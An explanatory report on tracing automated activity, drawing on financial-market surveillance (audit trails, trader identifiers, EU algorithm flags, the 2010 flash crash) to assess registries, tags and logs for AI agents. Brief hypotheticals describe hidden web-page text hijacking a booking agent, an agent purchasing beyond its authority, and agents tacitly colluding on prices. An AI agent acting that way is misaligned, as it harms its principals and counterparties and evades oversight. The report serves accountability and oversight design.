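# Registries and Activity Tags for AI Agents: Lessons from the Surveillance of Algorithmic Trading

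## Orders, agents and the four ways of making them visible

Registries and activity tags are used to trace what a piece of software does back to a person or organisation that can answer for it. A registry is a list, kept by an authority or a private body, that links an identifier to a responsible party. A tag is an identifier attached to each order or action to show which program or person produced it. Both are familiar tools of financial regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) that they are used because most securities transactions now take place electronically, at high speed and across many trading venues.

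Researchers, and later governments, have proposed similar arrangements for AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal with limited human direction, by taking actions such as sending messages, making purchases or running code. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also draws the comparison with trading, listing trading algorithms among the automated programs that oversight bodies already monitor.

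### How an order reaches the market

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a security, for example 500 shares of one company. A market order trades at the best price available when it arrives, while a limit order specifies a price. *Trade Execution* (2013), an SEC guide for investors, explains that people who trade online are not directly connected to the market, although many assume they are. Their orders go to a broker, who decides where to send them. The broker may send an order to an exchange, to a network that matches buyers with sellers automatically, or to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at publicly quoted prices. The broker's own firm may also fill the order from its inventory. Some market makers and exchanges pay brokers for sending them orders.

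US brokers owe their clients "best execution", a duty to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available. The SEC's example is a client who sells 500 shares when the quoted price is $20. If the broker finds a buyer at $20.05, the client receives $25 more than at the quoted price. But the market may move against the client while the broker looks for a better price. To judge whether the broker did its duty, a regulator has to know when the order arrived, where it went and what prices were on offer at that moment. The client sees little of this, and an exchange sees the order only once it gets there. The broker is a gatekeeper between them, a licensed firm that the activity must pass through and that is responsible for it.

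### What a trading algorithm decides

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of an order's terms with little or no human intervention. EU law counts decisions about whether to place the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. In a published answer, *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, excluded routers from the definition. Routers are programs that only pick the venue and pass the order on unchanged. ESMA included programs that slice a large order into smaller ones or redirect the unfilled part of an order to another venue.

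The threshold for algorithmic trading is therefore low. A fund manager may decide to buy 500 shares and have a program split the purchase into five orders of 100 over an hour. This is algorithmic trading because the program set the size and timing of each order, even though a human made the investment decision.

What counts as one algorithm is less obvious. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a briefing that ESMA issued in February 2026 separates the algorithm from the strategy. An algorithm is a set of computerised instructions that determines one or more parameters of an order. A strategy is the decision logic for pursuing a trading objective, such as profiting from price differences between markets, and it may run through several algorithms. A regulator who wants to label "the algorithm" has to choose between these levels, and the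 same choice is harder for AI agents. The two fields also overlap, since ESMA (2026) pointed to the extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading when it announced the briefing.

### What an AI agent is, and who stands behind it

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, so that an image classifier has a little and a language model that can plan and book a holiday has much more. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds a separate term, "agentic AI", which generally refers to several coordinated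 agents that divide a task between them.

To decide which products to catalogue in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set criteria that narrowed 95 candidates to 30. Among other tests, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls (requests to other software) without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer and choose its own tools. A fourth requirement, generality, would exclude a program that only slices share orders.

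AI agents are harder for lawmakers to define than algorithmic trading. An engineer can inspect a program to determine whether it sets the size of an order, but "limited supervision" and "complex goals" have no clear boundary. Staufer and colleagues also found that a single chat product can range from answering questions to acting on websites, so it may be an agent in one conversation but not in another.

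In everyday speech, people don't clearly distinguish between a model, an agent and an instance. A model is a trained AI system, such as one of the GPT or Claude families, and is not an agent by itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model together with supporting parts, such as memory and scaffolding (the software that structures calls to the model and connects it to tools). An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions. The paper compares an instance to a process in an operating system, because a computer can run the same program several times at once and gives each run its own number.

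Instances matter because copies of the same software can behave differently, for example when users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The model's name would rarely narrow an investigation much, since almost all the products in the *Index* depend on just three model families.

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and its principal is the one for whom it acts. When a travel company runs a booking agent for its customers, the company is the operator and each customer is a principal. A traveller who runs the same software on a home computer is both. The distinction can be less clear in business products. Staufer and colleagues describe agents that a client company assembles on another firm's platform, where neither party can fully see what the other contributed. As Chan and colleagues note, the agent itself is not a legal entity, so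 only a person or an organisation can be held responsible.

### Registry, tag, audit trail and disclosure

Four instruments make orders and agents visible, and each supplies an answer to a different question.

A registry is for finding out who is responsible. The usual comparison is with cars, where a number plate identifies the vehicle and the authority's register connects the plate to a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls the equivalent step for agents "identity binding" and stresses that the identity need not be public. An authority could hold it and disclose it only for legal action.

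A tag helps investigators find out which software acted. It can be coarse, showing only that some agent took part, or fine enough to single out one instance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the fine kind, so that investigators can tell apart the actions of otherwise identical copies. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, offer an aircraft's tail number as a model, since it identifies one plane and lets an inspector look up that plane's maintenance and past incidents. An investigator who has a tag but no registry doesn't know whom to contact. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an identifier establishes that an agent was involved in an activity, while registration also ties the agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority.

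An audit trail is a chronological, linked record of an order or task from start to finish. Investigators need one to reconstruct the sequence of events. In US share trading, the record covers the order's origin, each routing from one firm to the next, and any change, cancellation or execution. Each firm that handles the order reports it under its own identifier. A central repository then links these identifiers and gives the whole chain a single number, a method the SEC calls a "daisy chain".

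For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for logs of inputs, tool use, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. The trading record contains nothing comparable to the log of reasoning. However, the agent proposal has no central repository. Where several organisations' agents work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the trail coherent.

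Disclosure means telling the other party to an interaction that it is dealing with a machine. It is the only one of the four that serves the counterparty first and the authorities second. It conveys little, because people may know that they face an AI system and still not know which one, as Chan and colleagues point out. Disclosure is also uncommon. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied.

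### A share purchase and a flight booking

Suppose a fund manager tells a program to buy 500 shares. The program sends five orders of 100 shares, but the confirmation of the third arrives late, so the program assumes the order was lost and sends it again. The fund ends up with 600 shares. Now suppose a traveller tells an agent to book one seat to Lisbon for under €300. The agent pays for a seat, but the airline's confirmation page fails to load, so the agent books a second seat. In both cases, the software repeated an order that had already gone through because the confirmation was late or missing, and the two errors raise similar questions.

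| What a regulator needs to know | The program buying shares | The agent booking a flight | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The fund, and the broker that passed on its orders | The traveller, and the company that runs the agent | Registry |
| Which software acted? | The algorithm that sliced the order | The instance that made the booking | Tag |
| What happened, in what order? | Instruction, six orders, a late confirmation, six purchases | Instruction, search, payment, failed page, second payment | Audit trail |
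| Did the counterparty know? | Seldom important, since an exchange matches orders by price | The airline may have taken the agent for a human customer | Disclosure |

In the share case, six orders carry the same program's tag, their linked identifiers lead back to one instruction, and the timestamps show that the sixth order left before the late confirmation arrived. Together, these records allow an investigator to rule out a change of mind by the fund manager.

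The flight case is harder because the evidence is in two places. Chan and colleagues observe that the operator can generally see everything the agent produces, while a service provider, here the airline, sees only what reaches its own system. The airline has two payments for one passenger and, unless the bookings carry a tag, may be unable to tell whether software paid twice or the traveller clicked twice. Six of the 30 agents in the *Index* present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so the receiving site can confirm where they came from.

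The traveller's case also depends on what the agent had permission to do, which none of the four instruments records unless somebody writes it down. If the traveller authorised one seat, the second purchase was outside the agent's authority, but the answer is less clear if the instruction was only to "make sure I get there". A delegation is a grant of limited authority that states what an agent may do and until when. Booth and colleagues list delegation as a separate area of work, alongside identification and logging.

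Agents can also create other agents. The travel agent might start one copy to compare fares and another to pay. This resembles slicing a large order, except that a broker knows when it has split an order. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. In *IDs for AI Systems*, they propose linking each new instance's identifier to that of the instance that started it.

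### Why oversight bodies want to see

One reason to make orders visible is to investigate accidents. When prices move suddenly, as US share prices did in the "flash crash" of May 2010, the authorities have to work out which orders came first and which were reactions to them, and no single participant's records contain that sequence.

Misconduct such as spoofing is another reason to record orders as well as trades. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. The US statute, quoted in 2013 guidance from the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel" before execution. A successful spoofer's false orders never become trades, so the regulator needs records of cancellations as well as completed trades. Investigators must still infer the trader's intent from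 patterns in those records.

Records also help courts to divide liability. Suppose instead that hidden text on a web page had hijacked the agent and caused the second flight booking. The traveller, the operator and the page's author would then bear quite different degrees of responsibility, and a court could establish this only from a log of what the agent had read.

Finally, some behaviour is invisible to any one firm. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves money or data rapidly between organisations. One such agent may be harmless, but a vast number could overload servers or set off a crash in share prices. Agents that learned to keep prices high together might also look blameless individually. Financial regulators handle the same problem with human traders by adding up activity across firms. The CFTC, for example, collects identifying details from traders above a certain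 size so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers.

The same records would expose a good deal about ordinary people. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that if agents come to handle a large part of someone's affairs, information about the agents may amount to information about that person. The paper therefore proposes making the records more detailed for riskier activities and giving each authority only the access its task requires.

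## From paper questionnaires to the 2010 flash crash

For several decades, US regulators had to ask brokers to find out who had traded a share. They sent out questionnaires, called "blue sheets" after the colour of the paper, and the brokers filled in the details of each trade. Trading volumes rose sharply in the late 1980s, and the SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with a common electronic format, the electronic blue sheets. Regulators still chose a security and a period, requested records from the brokers and waited for replies.

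### What the blue sheets recorded

An electronic blue sheet gives the security, date, quantity and price of a trade, as well as where it took place and which firm was on the other side. For a customer's trade, the broker adds the customer's name, address and tax number, and the account's opening date. In 2001 the SEC wrote the system into a formal rule and added identifiers that help investigators recognise one institution trading through several accounts.

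The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), which adopted a later rule, notes that the blue sheets lacked the time of the trade and a uniform identifier for the trader. Without times, investigators sometimes used prices to estimate when trades took place. If a share fell steadily from $30 to $25, a sale at $28 presumably came before a sale at $26. But if the price then rose again, a sale at $28 could have come before or after the low.

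The missing identifier made it hard to add up one trader's activity. Each broker reported customers under the names in its own files, so a fund with accounts at four brokers might appear under four names. The sheets also covered only completed trades, so they left out a spoofer's cancelled orders.

Congress had known about these weaknesses since the market falls of October 1987 and October 1989, when the SEC struggled to establish the causes. The Market Reform Act of 1990 gave the SEC power to make large traders identify themselves. The SEC proposed rules in 1991 and again in 1994. The first version defined a large trader as anyone who traded at least 100,000 shares or $4 million of securities within 24 hours. Commenters objected to the threshold, the costs and the duty to supervise compliance, and the SEC adopted neither version.

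### Audit trails that could not be joined

Two enforcement cases produced better records. A 1996 settlement with the SEC required the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' self-regulatory body now called FINRA, to build an audit trail. Its Order Audit Trail System (OATS) held a time-ordered record of orders and trades in shares listed on Nasdaq. A settlement with several options exchanges in 2000 led to an equivalent for options, the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System, which also recorded quotations. Each system began with the markets of the organisations that had settled, and neither covered all US trading.

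To trace an order between records, an investigator needs a shared field precise enough to identify a single entry. Suppose a broker receives an order for 10,000 shares and sends half to each of two exchanges. If the exchanges assign unrelated order numbers, the investigator has to match the halves by time, size and price. On a busy day, several other orders may fit equally well. The SEC notes that some combinations of records had no adequate field in common, so staff had to link entries by hand. Converting files between formats introduced further errors.

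FINRA improved matters by merging OATS with data from exchanges whose markets it helped to supervise, but assembling a complete record was still slow and prone to error. Even a perfect match would usually have identified only the broker. The exchanges' audit trails did not identify the broker's customer in a uniform way, so the investigator had to go back to the blue sheets.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

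The flash crash began in the market for E-mini futures, which are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The holder of a contract gains or loses $50 for each point the index moves. In 2010 one contract was worth a little over $50,000. All E-minis trade on one electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

Share prices had been falling since the morning because of fears about Greek government debt. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the early decline as "significant, but not extraordinary". The agencies' final joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, places the start of the collapse at 2:32 p.m. New York time. At that moment, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its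 shareholdings against a fall.

The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the algorithm's target rose from 900 to 3,600. Volume usually indicates how much selling a market can absorb, but in a panic it may rise because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth, and this algorithm would then sell faster.

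At first, high-frequency traders, who use very fast programs to buy and sell within short periods, bought some of the contracts. Investors who wanted to hold them and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought some. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures while selling shares or funds that track the index, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

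Many individual shares kept falling. Some investors had left stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell at any price once a share drops to a chosen level. Sometimes the only remaining offers to buy were "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent. Market makers posted these to meet a duty to quote and didn't expect to trade at them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. Procter & Gamble's shares briefly fell 36%. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08.

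These were the extreme cases. Staff at the CFTC and SEC found that about 86% of US-listed securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. The main indices lost more than 5% within five minutes and regained it within ten, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed down 3.2%.

The agencies did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the seller was widely believed to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. US law generally forbids the CFTC from disclosing details about individual traders, so the regulator could know who had traded without the public finding out.

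### Reconstructing the crash

The agencies published preliminary findings after twelve days and their final report on 1 October 2010 (SEC, 2010). They therefore took almost five months to reconstruct about twenty minutes of extreme trading.

Within twelve days of the crash, SEC staff had the price, time and volume of trades in more than 19 billion shares. They also had the best buying and selling prices on each exchange, millisecond by millisecond, for over 7,800 securities. These data showed how far and how fast each share fell, but not who had sold or why buyers had withdrawn.

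To answer those questions, the staff needed the full order book, which shows the displayed offers waiting at each price, and an audit trail of every order. These records were scattered among exchanges, brokers and FINRA. Each exchange had its own rules for the contents, field names and layout of its audit trail. The SEC still had to request blue sheets to find the customers behind the orders.

The preliminary report therefore contains more hypotheses than findings about the stock market. Staff were still investigating whether futures had led shares down, and whether the exchanges' differing trading pauses had made the fall worse. They had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule out any of them.

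The CFTC was much further ahead. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, testified to Congress on 11 May, five days after the crash. The preliminary report cites his testimony in its account of a trader who had entered only sell orders. CFTC staff knew that this trader had started at about 2:32, finished at about 2:51 and accounted for an average of 9% of the volume in that period. They had also sent more than 40 large traders a "special call", which is a compulsory request for information.

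Futures records had weaknesses too. The CFTC received over 307,000 files, and its staff wanted the exchanges' trade registers to show who owned and controlled each account so they could identify traders faster. Better identifiers would have removed at most part of the delay in either market, because the agencies also had to work out how one group's selling had affected another's. But the CFTC could begin that analysis while the SEC was still collecting records.

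### Sorting 15,000 trading accounts

Kirilenko and three other economists, all former CFTC employees or contractors, used the futures records to study how different groups had behaved. The joint report relied partly on their preliminary analysis. In the December 2010 version of their paper, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), they sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six categories. The later published version keeps a similar scheme.

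The data covered every regular E-mini trade in the main contract during stock-market hours from 3 to 6 May. For each trade, the economists had the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and account identifiers for the buyer and seller. A sequence number put trades within the same second in order. Another field showed which side had accepted a waiting offer, and an order number linked trades from the same order.

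Nobody in the E-mini market has an official label such as "market maker", so the economists inferred each account's role from its trading. They first looked for intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day but hold little at any one time. An account had to pass three tests based on 3 to 5 May:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one of the days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
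- Its position during the day stayed close to its closing position. The typical gap, measured every minute as a root mean square, averaged no more than 0.5% of daily volume.

An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day holding about 500, with its position typically staying within about 50 contracts of that figure. The economists then split the intermediaries by activity and classified everyone else by what they did each day.

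| Category | Rule in the published study |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 intermediaries with the most trades |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries |
| Fundamental Buyers | At least 10 contracts in a day, with net purchases of at least 15% of the account's volume |
| Fundamental Sellers | At least 10 contracts in a day, with net sales of at least 15% of the account's volume |
| Small Traders | Fewer than 10 contracts in a day |
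| Opportunistic Traders | All remaining accounts |

Kirilenko and colleagues identified the intermediaries by their behaviour before the crash, so an account's trading on 6 May could not affect whether it was in the group. They used judgement to set the cut-offs and warn that other markets may need different ones.

The sixteen High Frequency Traders were a tiny share of the accounts but accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. Yet they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. A programme to sell 75,000 contracts involved far more than the two groups were willing to hold.

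The economists also compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this pattern did not change significantly during the crash. Market Makers normally did the reverse, but their pattern changed during the crash. Shortly before the five-second pause, as the price dropped further, High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

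These results suggest that high-frequency programs did not suddenly malfunction or behave unusually. They are weaker evidence on whether the programs made the fall worse, because holdings and prices influence each other and the economists drew no causal conclusion from the comparison. Opportunistic Traders took on most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. Some were probably the arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

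Nobody could have done the same study for US shares in 2010. The E-mini traded in one place, and every trade carried account identifiers, so the economists could see all of an account's trading in the contract. Shares, however, traded on many venues. Other researchers had used Nasdaq data in which the exchange had labelled the high-frequency firms, but in late 2010 Nasdaq's exchanges handled only about a third of trading even in Nasdaq-listed shares, so a firm that appeared to be selling there might have been buying elsewhere.

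### The Sarao case

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a futures trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of using an automated program to place large E-mini sell orders slightly above the market price. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to trade but gave other traders the impression of heavy selling. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

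The CME could trace Sarao's account and had questioned his orders before the crash, so the delay did not come from a missing identifier. The CFTC pursued the case after a tip from an outside trader who had noticed the pattern in market data.

When CFTC staff first investigated in May 2010, they concentrated on the accounts with the ten largest positions on each side of the market, a method that can miss a trader who influences the market through cancelled orders. Kirilenko and colleagues could miss such a trader too, because their data left out orders that never traded. An account identifier on every trade was enough to find the largest seller, but finding a spoofer also required searching the cancelled orders for a suspicious pattern.

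How much Sarao contributed to the crash is disputed. The CFTC argued that his false orders added to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that helped cause it. But Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and the agencies' 2010 report had explained the crash without it. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later re-examined the day's trading and considered the spoofing highly unlikely to have caused the crash. The two positions are partly compatible, because the orders could have weakened the market earlier in the afternoon without setting off the collapse. Sarao's guilty plea established that he had spoofed, but not what caused the crash.

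### An identifier for the largest traders

The first new tracing rule after the crash used the power that Congress had granted in 1990. The SEC had proposed the rule in April 2010, three weeks before the crash, and adopted it in the summer of 2011. The SEC said the crash underlined the need to gather data quickly on the most active traders.

The rule applies to anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million of securities in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. These thresholds are much higher than the 1991 ones. A large trader files a form describing its business, its affiliates and its brokers, and the SEC issues it a unique large trader identification number. The trader gives this number to every broker it uses and tells each one which accounts the number covers.

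The brokers must record the trader's number and the time of each trade, the two items missing from the blue sheets. When the SEC asks, they send the records through the existing electronic system, and the data must be available by the morning after the trade. Brokers also watch for customers who appear to have crossed the threshold without registering. Large traders had to identify themselves from December 2011, and the brokers' duties began in April 2012.

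An investigator can use the number to combine a firm's trades at several brokers without guessing whether similar names belong to the same customer. The SEC chose this approach partly because it could be added quickly and cheaply to a system that brokers already used. A full record of orders, which the SEC had proposed separately in May 2010 and required through Rule 613 in 2012, needed entirely new technology.

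The cheaper design had the same main limits as the blue sheets. Brokers still supplied data only on request, and only for completed trades, so the number was of little use against spoofing. The rule also covered shares and listed options but not futures, so neither the E-mini sell programme nor Sarao's futures orders would have triggered it.

Several commenters wanted the SEC to register only the entities that made investment decisions directly. The SEC instead placed the duty mainly on the parent company, so that it could see all the trading under common control. It accepted that this might provide less detail about individual traders within a group. An investigator can therefore use the number to trace an order to a company, but not to a specific trading program if the company runs several.

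## Marking the orders of each algorithm: Germany, the EU and Asia, 2013 to 2026

Germany was the first country in Europe to require a mark on each order showing which algorithm had produced it, which the US large trader number did not show. The German parliament passed the High-Frequency Trading Act on 28 February 2013, and the upper house raised no objection on 22 March, according to *High-frequency trading* (2013), a notice from BaFin, the German financial regulator. The act took effect that May. *Regulating Automated Trading* (2014), from the futures industry association FIA, lists the three requirements that mattered most to members of Eurex, the German derivatives exchange: high-frequency traders needed a licence, exchanges introduced order-to-trade ratios and fees for excessive use of their systems, and members had to mark algorithmic orders. The marking requirement began in April 2014.

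### The German mark

The act left the form of the mark to the exchanges. Deutsche Börse's *Flagging of Orders generated through algorithmic Trading* (2013), a circular to members of the Xetra share-trading system, announced a new field in order messages, the "Regulatory ID". Two of the system's connections did not support the marking, so members had to send their algorithmic orders through other connections. Markets Media's *Exchanges at Center of HFT Debate* reported that a yes-or-no flag was no longer enough because the identifier had to reflect the history of every algorithm involved in creating the order.

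Eurex's *Algo Flagging* (2014), a presentation for members, explains why surveillance staff wanted each algorithm's orders marked. When a human trader was responsible for an order, they could question that person. In an automated firm, several employees might each know part of the strategy, and firms were reluctant to explain it, even to regulators. Investigators also could not always reproduce a decision, because the program's logic or inputs might no longer be available. With an identifier, they could at least group the orders from the same process and ask the firm about it. The firm did not have to include its code in the order message.

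Members had to identify the algorithm each time it entered, changed or cancelled an order. The record of a cancelled order therefore included the algorithm that cancelled it, which is useful evidence in a spoofing case.

The duty applied whenever a program set at least one of seven things without human intervention: the security, whether to buy or sell, the size, the order type, the price limit, the trading venue or the moment of sending. The identifier applied to the whole "decision path", meaning the full sequence of automatic steps that led to the order.

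In one of Eurex's examples, a firm's system has five modules that can pass orders to one another. An order that goes through all five in sequence carries the identifier 12345, while one that starts in module 5 and continues through 3, 4 and 1 carries 5341. A firm could also number every path in advance, or have a database assign a new number whenever an order takes a new path. If an order can visit each module at most once, in any sequence, five modules allow 325 paths. Numbering that many in advance is possible but tedious, and a larger system would have far more paths.

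A changed program needed a new identifier if the change made it behave differently. Eurex gave examples of where to draw the line:

| Situation | Identifiers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program can spread an order evenly over time or follow the market's trading volume | Two | Each method has its own instructions |
| A program takes prices from a share's home market when it is open and from futures when it is closed | Two | The steps differ between the two periods |
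| A firm gets the same index value from a different supplier | One, unchanged | The instructions stay the same |
| A program receives the origin of each price but ignores it | One | The extra information has no effect on the path |
| A program waits ten seconds before acting on certain news | Two | The wait adds a step for some orders |

The same tests prevented a firm from hiding different activities under one label. Eurex described a member whose system, "my trading", both made markets and looked for price differences to exploit. The member would have broken the rule by using one identifier for the whole system.

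Orders that passed through a chain of brokers were harder to mark. If a client's algorithm produced an order with the identifier 123 and the broker passed it on unchanged, the exchange received 123 or a unique translation of it. But if the broker's own algorithm altered the order, for example by choosing a new venue or size, the broker had to send its own identifier, say 456, and could choose whether to add the client's. The exchange might then be able to identify only the last algorithm that handled the order, not the one that created it.

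Some technical functions were also exempt. A broker that automatically deleted all of a client's orders after losing the connection did not have to mark the deletions, because they were not part of a trading strategy. Automatic cancellations after a client exceeded a risk limit generally needed a mark, unless they belonged to a system that only forwarded orders.

These examples relied on guidelines from the exchange supervisor in the state of Hesse. The guidelines were not binding, but Eurex told members that full compliance would reduce their regulatory risk "towards zero". Parsons's *Algo flagging looms large in Germany* found that many futures firms did not know about the rule shortly before it began. FinTech Futures' *Algo tagging* accepted that regulators had good reason to know when a machine had generated an order, but questioned whether also identifying the algorithm went too far.

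### The EU order record

EU-wide rules followed in January 2018, when the directive MiFID II and the regulation MiFIR took effect. They require two sets of records, both of which identify algorithms. Exchanges keep a record of every order, including rejected and cancelled ones, and supply it when a regulator asks. Investment firms send regulators a report of each completed trade.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) lists the contents of the order record. Its fields are easiest to follow through an example. A charity has authorised a broker to choose investments for it. The broker's portfolio program, PORT-12, decides to buy 500 shares, and its execution program, SLICE-04, splits the purchase into five orders of 100. The broker is a member of the exchange. The exchange's record of the first order would include these entries:

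| Field | What it records | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exchange member that submitted the order | The broker's legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code |
| 2 | Whether a client used the member's direct electronic access to the exchange | False |
| 3 | The member's client | The charity's LEI |
| 4 | The person or algorithm within the member responsible for the investment decision | PORT-12 |
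| 5 | The person or algorithm within the member responsible for execution | SLICE-04 |
| 9 | The date and time of the event | 10:15:00.1234567, with the date |
| 15 | The event's sequence number | 88201 |
| 20 | The order's own code | 7730045 |
| 21 | The event | New order |

The other four orders have different order codes but the same entries in fields 1 to 5. A duplicate sixth order, like the one in the earlier example, would have those entries too. An investigator could search for SLICE-04 to find out whether the program had made the same mistake for other clients.

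Fields 4 and 5 are separate because a program that chooses investments can cause different problems from one that executes the orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes algorithms that decide which security to buy or sell from those that optimise order execution. If an employee of the broker had chosen the shares, field 4 would contain that person's national identifier, such as a passport or tax number, and field 5 would still contain SLICE-04.

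Field 4 covers only decisions made within the exchange member, so it would be blank if the charity had chosen the shares itself, even if it had used a program to choose them. Field 3 identifies only the client for whom the member submitted the order. If the charity had placed its order with a local bank that used the broker, the record would show the bank, and the investigator would have to ask the bank about the charity.

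### From short codes to full identities

Order messages usually don't contain the full identities. The broker might put the number 5120 in the client field and separately give the exchange a file that links 5120 to the charity's LEI. Short codes keep messages small, which matters to fast traders, and keep personal identifiers out of the trading system. The EU rules allow this because exchanges may store their records however they like and must use the prescribed formats only when they supply the data to a regulator.

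The exchange therefore has to find the client's full identity before it answers a request. It needs to know which broker sent the code, because another broker may use 5120 for a different client. It also needs the date if the first broker has since assigned the number to a new client. If a file is missing or outdated, the exchange may be unable to identify the client from an otherwise complete record. Errors in the parallel trade reports have led to fines.

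A regulator can use algorithm codes to tell that two orders came from the same program, but must ask the broker what the program does. A code such as PORT-12 is a label that the broker invented, whereas an LEI can be looked up in a public database that gives the organisation's name.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which governs the trade reports, sets three conditions for the label. It must be unique for each set of code or trading strategy, whatever securities or markets the algorithm trades in. The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version. It must also be unique over time, so the firm cannot give a retired algorithm's label to a new one. The order record uses the same system of labels.

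When several people or programs take part in executing an order, the firm names the one with primary responsibility. It must use criteria set in advance, so that it cannot choose a convenient answer after something goes wrong. The record contains only one name for execution, so if SLICE-04 sets the size of each order and another program selects the exchange, the second program may not appear. Under the German decision path, this combination would have had its own identifier.

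### Clocks

Sequence numbers put events in order within one exchange's records. Investigators need synchronized clocks to compare records from different exchanges and firms, so EU rules require those clocks to follow Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international time standard.

For high-frequency trading, a firm's clock may differ from UTC by at most 100 microseconds, or a ten-thousandth of a second. The 2017 rules, whose table appears in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), required timestamps precise to one microsecond. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) tightened this to 0.1 microseconds but kept the 100-microsecond limit. Exchanges whose systems respond within one millisecond must meet the same standards, while the clocks of slower exchanges may be off by up to one millisecond. The limit is one second for trades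 agreed by voice and for quotation systems that need a human response.

The extra digit helps to sort events recorded by the same clock, but it helps less with comparisons between firms. If one firm's clock is 100 microseconds fast and another's is 100 microseconds slow, the clocks differ by 200 microseconds even though both comply with the law. If the two firms then record events with timestamps 150 microseconds apart, an investigator cannot be certain which event happened first, however many digits the records contain.

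Firms must also be able to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply a timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. Otherwise, one firm might record when a program creates an order and another when the order leaves its systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) requires firms to review these arrangements at least once a year. It replaced the 2017 regulation because lawmakers had moved the clock requirement from the directive to MiFIR and extended it to firms that publish or consolidate trading data. The new clock rules have applied since 2 March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*.

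### What firms owe their regulators

MiFID II requires a firm that uses algorithmic trading to notify its home regulator and the regulators of the exchanges where it trades. The firm doesn't have to register each program. The home regulator can ask for a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, main risk controls and tests. High-frequency firms must keep a time-ordered record of all their orders, including cancellations, for five years.

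ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out what supervisors should expect from firms. It came after ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024 in response to a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. The briefing is not binding. It supplements the existing rules and addresses points on which national supervisors had taken different approaches.

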